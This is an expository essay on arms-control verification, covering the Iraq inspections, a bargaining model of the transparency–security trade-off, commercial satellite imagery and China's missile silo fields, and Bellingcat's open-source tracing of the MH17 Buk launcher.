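Over the next few years the inspectors dismantled most of what Iraq had built. Iraq hid most of its biological program until 1995, when a family quarrel led Saddam Hussein's son-in-law to defect. It suspended its remaining weapons programs by 1996, although it meant to restart them once the UN lifted sanctions. The IAEA later reported that no nuclear disarmament issues remained by December 1998, though it still had some questions about Iraq's past nuclear work. Yet Iraqi officials kept obstructing inspections.

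Coe and Vaynman attribute this to what else the inspectors might have learned. The United States was secretly helping Saddam's opponents to overthrow him. The CIA had placed agents in inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors had good reason to search Saddam's palaces, which were numerous and large enough to hide weapons work. But he also lived in them, and a search would have revealed how his guards protected him. The security office that concealed Iraq's weapons programs also protected Saddam himself, and almost all the visits Iraq blocked were to palaces or to sites connected with this office. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

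American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. The strength of that evidence depended on how likely they thought a disarmed Iraq was to obstruct too. Suppose they thought Iraq was equally likely to be armed or disarmed, and that an armed Iraq would block a palace visit 90 percent of the time. If they thought a disarmed Iraq would do so only 10 percent of the time, a blocked visit should have raised their estimate that Iraq was armed from 50 to 90 percent. If they had realized that a disarmed but frightened government would do so 80 percent of the time, their estimate should have risen only to 53 percent.

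Iraq's past deception made the mistake easier to make. US intelligence agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing forbidden weapons. According to Coe and Vaynman, the agencies based this conclusion almost entirely on presumption. Since Iraq had proved good at hiding things, the lack of direct evidence did not surprise the agencies. In a 2006 review released to the National Security Archive (2012), the CIA faulted its analysts for failing to look at Iraq's behavior "through an Iraqi prism".

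Another explanation for the obstruction is that Saddam wanted to deter Iran. After his capture, he told the FBI that he had lied about his weapons to keep Iran guessing, according to the National Security Archive (2013). Coe and Vaynman reject this account and see no evidence to corroborate it. Saddam's statement to his captors is some evidence, but the recordings are better evidence because the speakers were deciding what to do and did not expect Americans to hear them. Fear of Iran also does not explain why most of the visits Iraq blocked were to places connected with Saddam's own safety.

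Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that if inspections had posed no danger to the regime, Iraq would have accepted them and there would have been no war. This is less convincing, because from 1998 official US policy was to support Saddam's removal, and a clean inspection report would not necessarily have changed that. Iraq had reason to doubt that it would get anything lasting in return for full access.

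### A model of the bargain

Coe and Vaynman model the problem as a bargaining game between two states, called here the watcher and the builder. In each period they divide something in dispute, such as territory or influence. The watcher first decides whether to offer a division or take costly action, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms buildup of its own. If the watcher makes an offer, the builder decides whether to admit monitors and whether to accept. Rejecting the offer leads to conflict, which ends the game. If the builder accepts, it then decides whether to spend an amount *k* on arming.

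The watcher cannot see this last decision. An attempt to arm succeeds within the period with probability *λ*, and everyone then learns of the new weapon. If the attempt fails, the watcher's intelligence detects it with probability *τ*. The watcher never gets a false alarm. Both states know everything else, including how each would fare in a conflict.

If there is no deal, the builder arms and keeps monitors out. According to the Coe and Vaynman appendix, it keeps them out because whatever they saw besides the arming would put it at a disadvantage in a conflict. It isn't trying to hide the arming itself, which the watcher already expects.

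In a deal, the watcher makes better offers as long as it does not catch the builder arming. If both rely only on intelligence, a deal is possible when

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ −*k* + *δλG*.

Here *δ* is the discount factor, the present value of one unit received next period. *S* is the surplus the two sides jointly gain from avoiding an arms race or war, and so the most the watcher can offer for good behavior. *G* is how much better off the builder would be if it got the new weapon than if the watcher caught and punished it. The expression in brackets is the chance that the watcher learns of the cheating by the next period, either because the weapon appears or because intelligence detects a failed attempt. The left side is what the builder expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain, minus the cost.

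Suppose that *δ* = 0.95, *λ* = 0.1, *k* = 0.1, *S* = 2 and *G* = 10. In the model, the disputed goods are worth 1 per period, or 20 over the whole future at this discount factor, so *G* = 10 means the new weapon would bring the builder half of everything at stake. The right side is −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.85. The left side is 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9*τ*) × 2, or 0.19 + 1.71*τ*. A deal holds only if *τ* is at least 0.66/1.71, or about 0.39.

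The watcher therefore doesn't need perfect intelligence, but the level required depends heavily on the other numbers. *τ* need only be 0.14 if the surplus doubles to 4, but must be 0.93 if the chance of arming successfully in one period doubles to 0.2. Weapons that states can build quickly and pass off as civilian goods are hard to limit because the watcher needs better intelligence and is less likely to have it.

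Inspections can make an otherwise unworkable deal possible by raising *τ*. In this example, if the watcher's satellites and spies provide a *τ* of only 0.2, inspections that raise *τ* to 0.4 are enough, provided they reveal nothing else. But inspectors may also learn where to strike or whom to recruit. The watcher might then do better by attacking than by keeping its promises, and a builder that expects this will not admit inspectors.

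An inspection deal therefore has two requirements. Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the watcher would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Suppose 20 is at stake, and expelling the inspectors and arming would be worth 6 to the builder. A deal must give the builder at least 6, so the watcher can get at most 14. The two can still agree on a division if an attack using the inspectors' information would be worth 13 to the watcher, but not if it would be worth 15. When no level of access meets both requirements, this transparency–security trade-off makes a deal impossible, even though both states would save money by making one. The appendix extends the model to two states that can each arm and inspect, and finds that a severe trade-off for either state is enough to prevent a deal.

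Coe and Vaynman conclude that when inspections reveal nothing else, some level of inspection will always make a deal possible, however tempting it is to cheat. This assumes that a state can do little arming in one period. In the example, once *λ* passes about 0.21, even certain detection does not deter the builder, because it is too likely to finish the weapon before the watcher can respond. The conclusion therefore applies better to fleets and missile forces, which take years to build, than to a weapon that a state could finish in one quick step.

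How severe the trade-off is depends on what else is at the site. Reactors and enrichment plants are usually large, few and separate from the armed forces, so inspectors there see little of military value besides the nuclear work. Experiments on bomb design are small and resemble ordinary explosives tests, so inspectors looking for them might have to search many military bases. Coe and Vaynman use this difference to explain why the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of nuclear plants but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

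A neutral inspectorate could in principle avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state was complying. Both states would have to trust it to report violations honestly and to keep everything else from the other side's spies. In Iraq, the CIA's use of UNSCOM undermined that trust.

### Empty cupboards between the world wars

The great powers faced the same problem in the 1920s and 1930s. They signed treaties at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 that limited their large warships but did not provide for inspections. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. Britain's Admiralty considered inspection unnecessary for counting ships or measuring guns because "there can be no real doubt as to the facts". Spies might miss a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty did not think that mattered much.

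The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. Factories that made airliners could switch to bombers, and conscription gave a country a reserve of trained men it could call up quickly. Spies could not reliably tell these preparations from civilian activity, so limits would have required inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections were feasible because the Allies had supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and even the French admitted that the system had worked. That judgment looks generous, since the German army was meanwhile arranging secret training and weapons work in the Soviet Union.

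France insisted on inspections to keep Germany weaker than itself. Britain refused them, largely because it was hiding its military weakness. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only as long as other countries did not know. Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that inspectors would show the French how little it could do to keep that promise. American officials worried that Japan would learn too much through inspections about the defenses of the Philippines.

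Coe and Vaynman examined British and American records and found little support for some historians' suggestion that governments chose to limit weapons they considered offensive. Delegates argued about which weapons were offensive, but each government tended to describe the ones it relied on as defensive.

Their third group of cases is the superpower arms race of the Cold War, when most agreements covered only what each side could check for itself. They calculate that the arms races in all three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending in the past two centuries, adjusted for inflation. The trade-off did not cause all of that spending. Some of it would have happened anyway, because the rivals disagreed about much more than inspections.

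### Which technologies are easiest to limit

Warships and aircraft fared differently partly because the technologies differ. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares technologies by their distinguishability, which is how easily military use can be told apart from civilian use, and their integration, which is how widely a technology is used across a state's armed forces and economy. A deal requires more monitoring when the two uses are hard to distinguish, and an inspection exposes more when the technology is highly integrated. For example, inspectors checking a drone factory for armed models might also learn how the country makes its other drones and how many it could produce in wartime.

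Vaynman and Volpe cover 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. They count some more than once because the technology changed so much over time, which gives 29 episodes in four zones.

| Military use | Integration | Episodes | Examples | Agreements reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Low | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970, early satellites | Yes, with various kinds of monitoring |
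| Hard to distinguish | Low | 6 | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons | Some, often with intrusive inspections |
| Easy to distinguish | High | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Many, relying on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | High | 5 | Cyber weapons, modern drones, biotechnology since 1953 | Almost none |

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart because the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. Nuclear technology is also quite isolated from the rest of a country's forces and economy. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviets would use IAEA inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but they did not mention a wider military risk. They also thought inspections could help them, since the Soviets would have less reason to attack if they could confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

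Vaynman and Volpe call the last zone in the table the "dead zone", and they expect military AI to fall into it. Space technology moved there in the 1970s, as satellites spread through the armed forces and the economy and spacecraft learned to maneuver close to one another. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In the 1978 and 1979 talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans replied that the shuttle was not a weapon, but could not find a way to prove this. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify, and that inspections of satellites could reveal too much.

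Long-range rockets, by contrast, became easier to identify as military or civilian. In the early 1960s the Soviets used the same boosters and launch sites for space flights and missiles. By 1971 their missiles were in silos, while their space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centers, so American analysts could easily tell the two apart. Vaynman and Volpe think this helped make the missile agreements of the 1970s possible, independently of any improvement in satellites.

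The main exception in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe count it in their favor because it has no effective verification. But they expect no agreements in this zone, so it would be more accurate to say that states can agree on such technologies if they are willing to do without verification. Some other episodes are weak evidence either way. Attempts to limit early rockets failed, and nobody had much interest in limiting early firearms. Victors imposed the rules for airships, railcars and torpedoes on defeated countries. The zone with the best prospects has only two episodes, both from the superpowers' nuclear and space competition, which is a thin basis for a general rule.

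### When better sensors make states less safe

Coe and Vaynman expect better sensors to help arms control by making inspections unnecessary. In their model, better intelligence raises *τ* without improving the watcher's chances in a war, but real satellites can also improve those chances. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that advances in sensing endanger nuclear forces that survive by hiding.

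A state deters a nuclear attack by making sure enough of its weapons would survive to strike back. It can do this by building many of them, putting them in hardened silos, or hiding them on trucks and submarines. Lieber and Press argued that accurate warheads had largely defeated hardening, and that radar satellites, drones, other sensors and faster data processing were now eroding concealment. They therefore warned about arms control, because a smaller arsenal gives an attacker fewer targets to find.

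One reply is that an attacker has to find nearly everything. If a country has 50 mobile launchers and an attacker has an independent 95 percent chance of finding and destroying each one, the attacker has only about an 8 percent chance of destroying them all, and on average two or three survive. A satellite image also goes out of date as soon as a launcher moves, so the attacker has to track the launcher until a weapon arrives. The defender can use decoys, tunnels and jamming. Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter, in *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (2016), judged that the United States had little prospect of keeping a significant ability to limit the damage from a Chinese nuclear strike, even though it could destroy a large part of China's force.

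These replies are strongest for large countries with many launchers. A state with a dozen launchers and few good roads has much less room for error. It may object to being watched from space for the same reason it objects to inspectors, and may refuse a treaty that bans camouflaging its launchers.

### Domestic politics

Some scholars think domestic politics is the main obstacle to arms control. They argue that governments can design adequate monitoring, but their own hawks or armed forces prevent them from agreeing to it. Coe and Vaynman reply that these domestic quarrels are mostly about monitoring. Hawks demand more access because they think the other side is more likely to cheat, or that cheating would matter more. If access posed no security risk, a government could give the most skeptical faction the inspections it wanted.

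An American dispute from 1984 supports the argument that there is a trade-off between transparency and security. While preparing proposals for a chemical weapons treaty, the office of the secretary of defense wanted inspectors to have unimpeded access to all military and government-owned sites. The intelligence agencies, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department objected that this would open secret American facilities to the Soviet Union.

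A politician who opposes any treaty can demand inspections that the other side is sure to refuse. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that American negotiators sometimes proposed inspections that the United States would not itself have accepted, confident that Moscow would reject them. In the archives, a demand meant to block a treaty can look like a sincere one. Some hawks also want military superiority and would not accept equal limits however thorough the monitoring. Coe and Vaynman answer that even these hawks should prefer to get superiority as cheaply as possible, but a treaty can provide it only if the other side agrees to remain inferior.

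Domestic politics can also make agreements more likely. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. She argues that agreements become more likely when political upheaval in one country leaves others unsure how it will behave. States that had relied on an informal understanding may hedge by writing it down and exchanging some information. Those that had expected a rival to cheat may now think a deal worth the risk, but only with intensive monitoring. In late 1986, Gorbachev's advisers were studying President Reagan's falling popularity and the Iran–Contra scandal. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers met with him and argued about whether the new Soviet leaders were serious. That December, the two governments signed the INF Treaty, which included intrusive inspections.

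Vaynman's theory better explains when rivals will risk an agreement than what they will let inspectors see. It also suggests why the United States and Iraq never reached a deal. Saddam stayed in power throughout, and American officials remained so sure he would cheat that they didn't think an agreement was worth the risk.

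## Satellite images that anyone can buy

A government that turns inspectors away still cannot easily stop a satellite from photographing its territory. For most of the Cold War only the United States and the Soviet Union had sharp pictures from space, and they rarely published them. Companies now sell such pictures to newspapers, researchers and foreign governments. In 2021 a few American analysts used them to find hundreds of unannounced missile silos that China was building in its northern deserts.

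### The end of the superpowers' monopoly

In 1972 the United States launched Landsat 1, a civilian satellite whose pictures anyone could obtain. Its resolution, the ground distance covered by one pixel, was 80 meters, so an aircraft carrier would have been about four pixels long. In April 1986, while Moscow was playing down the accident at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, news organizations showed pictures of the site from an American civilian satellite and a French commercial one. *More to See and More to Hide* (Wilson, 2021) treats this coverage as a sign that governments had lost their total monopoly on watching from space.

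The journalists who got the number of burning reactors wrong had very coarse pictures. Civilian satellites then generally could not show anything smaller than 10 meters across, so a reactor hall was a small cluster of pixels. Sharper images do not prevent all such mistakes. Underground nuclear test sites, like the Indian ones that journalists misplaced in 1998, show little above ground. *Growth of commercial satellite imagery analysis raises ethical challenges*, by Puccioni and Ashdown, points out that government interpreters train for months and have a colleague check their work before release, while many outside analysts do neither. Forgery is another risk. In 2014 Russia's defense ministry published satellite images to blame Ukraine for shooting down a Malaysian airliner, and the investigative group Bellingcat found that someone had altered them.

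The US Congress created a licensing system for private imaging satellites in 1984, but no company obtained a license until 1993. By then French satellite images had been outselling Landsat's for several years. President Clinton loosened the rules on sales to foreigners in 1994 because officials feared that France, Russia and India would take over the market. The government kept the power to restrict what American companies photograph and sell. In September 1999 the American company Space Imaging launched a satellite with one-meter resolution. Puccioni and Ashdown count five commercial high-resolution satellites in 2010 and nearly 50 in 2019.

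Another American company, Planet, built many small satellites instead of a few high-resolution ones. By 2018 it had about 150 in orbit, enough to photograph the whole Earth every day. This greatly shortened the revisit time, the interval between chances to photograph the same place.

*Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) reports that several companies now sell images with a resolution of 25 centimeters or better, enough to see a person. In 2010 most of them offered close to one meter at best, enough to spot a plane on a runway but not to identify its type. Korda also writes that the larger satellite fleets can image the entire globe every day at 50 centimeters, but this probably combines two separate services. In 2021 Planet's daily images had a resolution of about 3 meters, and the company took sharper ones of places that it or its customers had chosen.

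Some low-resolution images are free, but Korda warns that analysts working alone often cannot afford the high-resolution ones they need. The cost depends mainly on how much ground they want to cover and how often. At $10 per square kilometer, a single picture of a 50-square-kilometer military base would cost $500. Covering a 1,000-square-kilometer missile field once a week for a year would cost $520,000, and covering all of China just once would cost almost $100 million.

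### Light, radar and heat

Optical cameras record reflected sunlight. Their pictures are the easiest to interpret, but they don't work in the dark or through cloud, roofs or tarpaulins. Hyperspectral cameras, which divide light into many narrow bands of color, can distinguish a camouflage net from the plants around it. But they need a lot of power and data processing, and Wilson expected sharp ones to remain scarce for at least five to ten years.

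Radar satellites send out radio pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. A small antenna would normally produce a blurred picture, but synthetic aperture radar produces a sharper one by combining echoes received at many points along the satellite's orbit, as if one enormous antenna had received them. Analysts can also compare two radar images taken from the same path on different days. If nothing on the ground has moved, the echoes match closely. A heavy truck that shifts the gravel on a road changes the echoes, so the comparison can reveal traffic after the truck has gone, but not what the truck was carrying. Metal roofs block radar, and even a covering of chicken wire can create glare that obscures whatever is underneath, according to Issues in Science and Technology.

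Thermal sensors record infrared radiation, and warmer objects emit more of it. The sensors can show that a plant is discharging warm water or that a supposedly idle building is heated. Clouds block the radiation, insulation weakens it, and thermal images are usually much coarser than optical ones. The thermal pixels of the latest Landsat satellites are 100 meters wide, so a small hot object blends into its surroundings.

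A government that learns what exposed its activities can hide the evidence. In 2013, Western media reported, based on satellite images, that a hot-water line from North Korea's Yongbyon reactor was active, a good sign that the reactor was running. North Korea then tried to hide the line.

### Why building is easier to catch than moving

Suppose a mobile missile launcher stands in the open for two hours a day, and cloud spoils half of all satellite passes. If one satellite passes each day at a random hour, its chance of photographing the launcher is 2/24 × 1/2, or about 4 percent. If satellites pass every two hours, one always comes over while the launcher is out, and the chance rises to 50 percent. With radar satellites on the same schedule, the chance would be close to 100 percent, because radar works through cloud.

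A silo field that takes a year to build stays in the open the whole time. A satellite that passes over once a day has 365 chances to photograph it, about 180 of them without cloud. Even one pass a week would produce about 26 clear pictures.

Watching for longer helps much less with a mobile launcher than with a silo. If each day's pass is independent, one satellite passing daily has a 72 percent chance of photographing the launcher at least once in 30 days. But that picture is out of date once the crew drives off, while a picture of a silo is still useful years later.

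The example leaves out several things, most of which make the launcher harder to find. Optical satellites need daylight, and many cross a given place at about the same local time each day. A crew that knows the timetable can keep its launcher in a shed until the satellite has gone, which cuts the chance from 4 percent to zero. India did this before its 1998 nuclear tests, keeping people out of sight when American satellites passed over the test site, reportedly only every three days. Satellites that can look sideways are harder to avoid, because their orbits don't reveal exactly what they will photograph. Cloudy weather also tends to last for days, so clear pictures come in clusters. The gaps between clusters could hide a week of troop movements but are too short to hide a year of digging.

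The example also assumes that the satellite is pointing at the right place, that its picture is sharp enough and that somebody looks at it. An analyst who is late can still study a construction site in old pictures, so frequent imagery exposes construction far better than movement. When Wilson was writing, Maxar, another American company, was planning satellites that could revisit some places up to 40 times a day. Wilson still doubted that satellites would be able to track hidden mobile weapons adequately in the following several years.

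### How analysts found China's silo fields

The discovery of 2021 began with a short clip of a military exercise on Chinese state television. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, matched the scenery in the clip to satellite images, which led him in 2019 to a large missile training area near Jilantai in Inner Mongolia. The group's *China's Expanding Missile Training Area* reports that silos with lids about six meters across were under construction there. The builders covered the first few with solid sheds. In early 2021 they put up inflatable domes over ten more sites, like those that cover tennis courts in winter. The domes kept out cold and sandstorms and hid the work from satellites.

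American officials were meanwhile warning that China would at least double its nuclear arsenal. Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist on Chinese nuclear forces at the Middlebury Institute in California, had heard a rumor in Washington that China was adding many long-range missiles. He asked Decker Eveleth, a young researcher there, to look into it. Eveleth searched Planet's images for the domes and found them in the desert near Yumen, in Gansu province. *Chinese ICBM Silos* (Lewis and Eveleth, 2021) counted 120 sites across about 700 square miles, each about three kilometers from its nearest neighbor. The Washington Post broke the story on June 30 with a count of 119.

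There was other evidence besides the domes. Earlier pictures of some sites showed workers digging a round hole, which they later covered. Trenches, apparently for cables, ran from each of several buried structures to ten of the sites, as one would expect if the structures were launch control centers.

High-resolution satellites would have been poor tools for this search. Each image covered only about 30 square miles, so it would have taken at least 23 to cover the Yumen field and more than 120,000 to cover China. Planet's images were coarser but covered everything almost daily. At 3 meters per pixel, a silo lid is only two pixels across, and a 20-meter launcher is about seven pixels long and one pixel wide. The domes that hid the silos made the sites much easier to find, because each covered about 4,100 square meters, or some 460 pixels.

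Even with daily coverage, the construction at Yumen was not reported until 15 months after it started in March 2020, although most of it took place after February 2021. Lewis and Eveleth missed the earlier work until they went back through the archive. The first 11 shelters were solid sheds, so someone looking only for domes could easily have overlooked them.

Once analysts knew about the domes, they quickly found other fields. Matt Korda, a colleague of Kristensen's, found one near Hami in Xinjiang, 380 kilometers northwest of Yumen. The Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field*, published in late July, reported domes over 14 sites and cleared ground at another 19. It estimated about 110 silos from the outline of the whole grid, most of which was still empty desert. The Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*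 records that the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute disclosed a third field on August 12, at Hanggin Banner near Ordos in Inner Mongolia. The total later came to about 320 silos.

Some people suggested that the sites were wind farms, which can look similar in less detailed images. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* describes places elsewhere in China with a similar pattern but closer spacing, which sharper images showed to be foundations for wind turbines. SpaceNews (2021) also reported that an analyst using radar images had identified turbines and roads among the silos at one field. But turbines do not need the domes or the cable trenches to a control center. A radar image of one Yumen dome showed some activity at its center, where the hole was expected, but little else that analysts could identify. Stronger evidence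 for silos came later in the year, when builders took down more than 40 of the shelters. Underneath were what looked like silo hatches on raised mounds, with wide-turning roads for long trucks.

### How many missiles were in the silos

None of this showed how many missiles China would put in the silos. In the late 1970s the United States had planned to move 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters, so that a Soviet attacker would have to destroy every shelter. China had considered a similar scheme in the 1980s but instead built fake silos, shallow holes disguised to look real. Lewis leaned strongly toward the view that China would likewise move a smaller number of missiles among the new silos, while Eveleth was neutral.

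The photographs of the 230 silos at Yumen and Hami were consistent with very different numbers of missiles and warheads. At the American ratio of 23 shelters per missile, the silos would hold ten missiles. The Federation of American Scientists calculated that if China put a single-warhead missile in every silo, the number of warheads on its long-range land-based missiles could rise from about 185 to 415. With three warheads on each new missile, the total would be 875.

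For five years Beijing neither confirmed nor denied that the silos existed. In January 2022 the head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry avoided confirming them and said, with some truth, that satellite images were a poor basis for estimating China's arsenal.

US officials soon agreed that the fields existed, but they took longer to report what was in them. The Pentagon's 2024 report on the Chinese military assessed that China had loaded at least some missiles. The next report, released in December 2025, assessed that more than 100 silos were "likely loaded" with DF-31-class missiles. Lewis and Eveleth had expected the DF-41, a different missile that can carry several warheads. If the Pentagon is right, about two-thirds of the silos may still be empty.

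Outsiders cannot check that figure. Korda (2026) wrote in a January review, *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, that the Federation's analysts had watched all three fields in commercial images and had not found enough evidence to support it. He thought the Pentagon might be relying on agents or intercepted communications. Loading a missile takes far less time than building a silo, so a satellite is much less likely to photograph it, and the closed lid then hides the missile. The Pentagon also reported that corruption had left some silos with malfunctioning lids, which a picture of a closed silo would be unlikely to reveal.

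Estimates of China's total stockpile have risen more slowly than the silo count suggested they might. The Federation estimated about 350 warheads in 2021. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at about 600. The Pentagon estimated a total in the low 600s through 2024 and still expected more than 1,000 by 2030.

Analysts continue to find new construction around the fields. In May 2026, the Reuters investigation *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos* (Torode, Chen and Kawoosa, 2026) used satellite images to show a sprawling network of military sites nearby. Two months later, in a documentary on Chinese state television, Cui Daohu, an engineering officer in the Rocket Force, described building missile positions that could survive an attack and called them "strategic trump cards". *Nakon godina nagađanja Kina prvi put priznala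 što drži u silosima* (2026), in the Croatian newspaper Jutarnji list, called this the first public comment on the silo project from a source tied directly to the Chinese state. Its headline overstated what Cui had said by claiming that China had admitted what it keeps in the silos, since he did not name the missile. *Cartas de triunfo estratégicas* (2026), from the Russian state outlet RT en Español, interpreted his description as pointing to silos for the older DF-5. China has also been building more DF-5 silos in other parts of the country.

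### Who decides what the public sees

Governments used to decide whether, when and how to release sensitive information about foreign rivals. Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos (2021), in *Private Eyes in the Sky*, call this the disclosure decision and argue that private groups with satellite images can now make it too. After meeting North Korea's leader in 2018, President Trump announced that the country was no longer a nuclear threat. Within months, news organizations were reporting on 13 hidden North Korean missile bases that researchers had identified in commercial images. More images the following year showed North Korea rebuilding a missile site it had partly dismantled, and Trump had to acknowledge that its arsenal had grown.

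Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos used survey experiments to test how commercial satellite images affect support for leaders and their foreign policies. In such experiments, researchers vary the information that respondents receive and compare their answers. The images shifted opinion, and depending on what they showed, they either strengthened or weakened the effect of similar information from the government. Private images can therefore help a president who makes a claim about a foreign weapons program, or hurt him or her if they don't support the claim.

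Private analysts may not have become independent of governments. When the first two silo fields in China were revealed, Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos stressed in Good Authority, a political science site, that private satellites and think tanks had exposed some of Beijing's most closely guarded secrets. Müller (2023), in *Satellites and the Changing Politics of Transparency in World Politics*, replies that the US government had prompted the search by claiming that China was expanding its arsenal. An Air Force institute found the third field, and the head of US nuclear forces encouraged outside analysts to "keep looking". The analysts' finds supported Washington's warnings without the government having to release any of its own satellite images. Most of the satellite companies were American, and many had government contracts.

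Müller's account fits the silo case well, but the North Korean images embarrassed the US government, so analysts do not find only what Washington would like them to find. Even in the silo case, Washington had made only a general claim. Eveleth gave locations, which other people could check by buying pictures of the same desert. They cannot use such pictures to check the Pentagon's statement that more than 100 silos are loaded.

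The analysts had much less control over how others used their work. Lewis, Korda and Kristensen favored arms control, and suggested that China might be building silos because it feared an American first strike. Advocates of a larger American arsenal took the same images as proof that the United States had to improve its nuclear forces. In March 2022 the head of American nuclear forces told Congress that the three silo fields vindicated his earlier warnings, while China continued to build.

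## Phones, posts, public records and intercepted messages as evidence

Satellites have trouble following a missile launcher on the move, but people on the ground may photograph it as it passes. On July 17, 2014, a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed separatists were fighting the Ukrainian army, and killed all 298 people on board. By that evening, people were sharing pictures online of a Buk, a tracked vehicle that carries four anti-aircraft missiles, in towns near the crash site. Investigators used the pictures to reconstruct the launcher's route and trace it to a Russian brigade.

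### Following a launcher through photographs

Bellingcat's *Origin of the Separatists' Buk* (2014) describes how six investigators traced the launcher, mostly with material publicly available online. They started by collecting posts. Two Twitter users had mentioned the launcher and its convoy in the town of Torez, in three posts between 12:07 and 12:26 p.m. The crash happened at about 4:20, so the users could not have invented the sightings to explain it. The time of a post shows only the latest a sighting could have happened. For example, somebody reported the launcher in Donetsk at 12:32, when others had already seen it in Torez, well to the east. Twitter also showed visitors who were not logged in Pacific time, which was ten hours behind Ukraine.

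Investigators then compared fixed features in each picture, such as a bend in the road, a row of trees or a shop sign, with satellite images and street-level photographs to find out where it was taken. One video showed the launcher with a missile missing. Russia's defense ministry said it was filmed in a town held by the Ukrainian army, citing an address on a roadside billboard. Bellingcat located the scene in separatist-held Luhansk, where a resident had photographed the same billboard with different wording.

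The time of day can be estimated from the length and direction of a shadow. The height of an object divided by the length of its shadow is the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon, and the shadow's direction shows the sun's compass direction. In Torez in mid-July, the sun is due south at about 12:30 p.m. Over the next hour it moves about 29 degrees to the west but sinks by less than three. The shadow of a one-meter post grows only from about 51 to 56 centimeters, while its direction changes by about half a degree a minute. Direction is therefore the better measure of time around noon, and an error of five degrees changes the estimate by about ten minutes.

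Bellingcat used shadows to estimate that a photograph in Torez was taken at 12:30 and one in Snizhne, the next town, at 1:30. The second estimate is consistent with Associated Press reporters' sighting of a launcher in Snizhne about three hours before the crash. Shadows cannot establish the date, because the sun follows almost the same path in late May as on the day of the crash. To date a photograph, investigators need other evidence, such as the weather or the earliest copy of the picture online.

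The team collected 16 videos of a military convoy that drove from Kursk, in Russia, toward the Ukrainian border between June 23 and 25 to find out where the launcher had come from. Soldiers of the 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade had posted pictures of the trip, and number plates in those pictures matched vehicles in the videos. One launcher had a worn number, which the team wrote as 3x2. Its white markings were in the same positions as those on the launcher photographed in Donetsk on July 17.

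The panel above a Buk's tracks dents easily, which gives its lower edge an irregular outline that can help identify the launcher. Of the launchers Bellingcat compared, 3x2 had the outline closest to that of the launcher photographed in Donetsk, but the two outlines differed at one point. The team reasoned that a dent sticking outward would explain the difference, because the Donetsk photograph was taken at an angle. Two of the convoy videos showed such a dent. This was a fair test because the videos could have shown a smooth panel instead.

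Bellingcat's *The Lost Digit* (2016) identified the Buk launcher as number 332 from seven features, including its mix of wheels and the soot around its exhaust. Interfax-Ukraine's *Bellingcat Buk report* explained that no single feature was enough. If each feature appeared on one launcher in four, and the features were independent, a wrong launcher would match all seven about once in 16,000 times. The real chance of a mistake is higher because launchers in the same unit may share wheels and styles of lettering. The 2014 comparison also included a 2010 photograph of launcher 332, whose outline fitted less well than 3x2's. New dents over those four years may explain the difference, in which case the "fingerprint" is reliable only for pictures taken fairly close together in time.

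Evidence of this kind disappears quickly. By November 2014, a post giving the time of one video had gone, along with the profile of a soldier who had published pictures of the convoy. Careful investigators save the whole page with its address and the time they saved it. They also compute a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash shows that the file has not changed since it was saved, but not that it was genuine.

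### What investigators and courts confirmed

In May 2018, three and a half years after Bellingcat named the brigade, an international team of police and prosecutors reached the same conclusion. The team had made its own "fingerprint" of the launcher and compared it with many others, as one of its leaders explained in the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Speakers text JIT MH17 press meeting 24 5 2018* (2018). The two investigations were not fully independent. RFE/RL reported that the official team retraced the convoy from social media videos, which Bellingcat had also used.

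A Dutch court examined a much wider range of evidence, and in November 2022 it convicted three separatist leaders in absentia of murder and acquitted a fourth man. The District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022) explains how the court located the launch site. A man in Torez had photographed a trail of smoke from his balcony. Forensic experts examined his camera and memory card, and the Dutch weather institute verified the time. Another photograph, taken in Snizhne, showed the trail from a different direction, and the two lines of sight crossed slightly west of the village of Pervomaiskyi. Satellite images of a field there showed a dark patch and wide vehicle tracks that had appeared between July 16 and 20.

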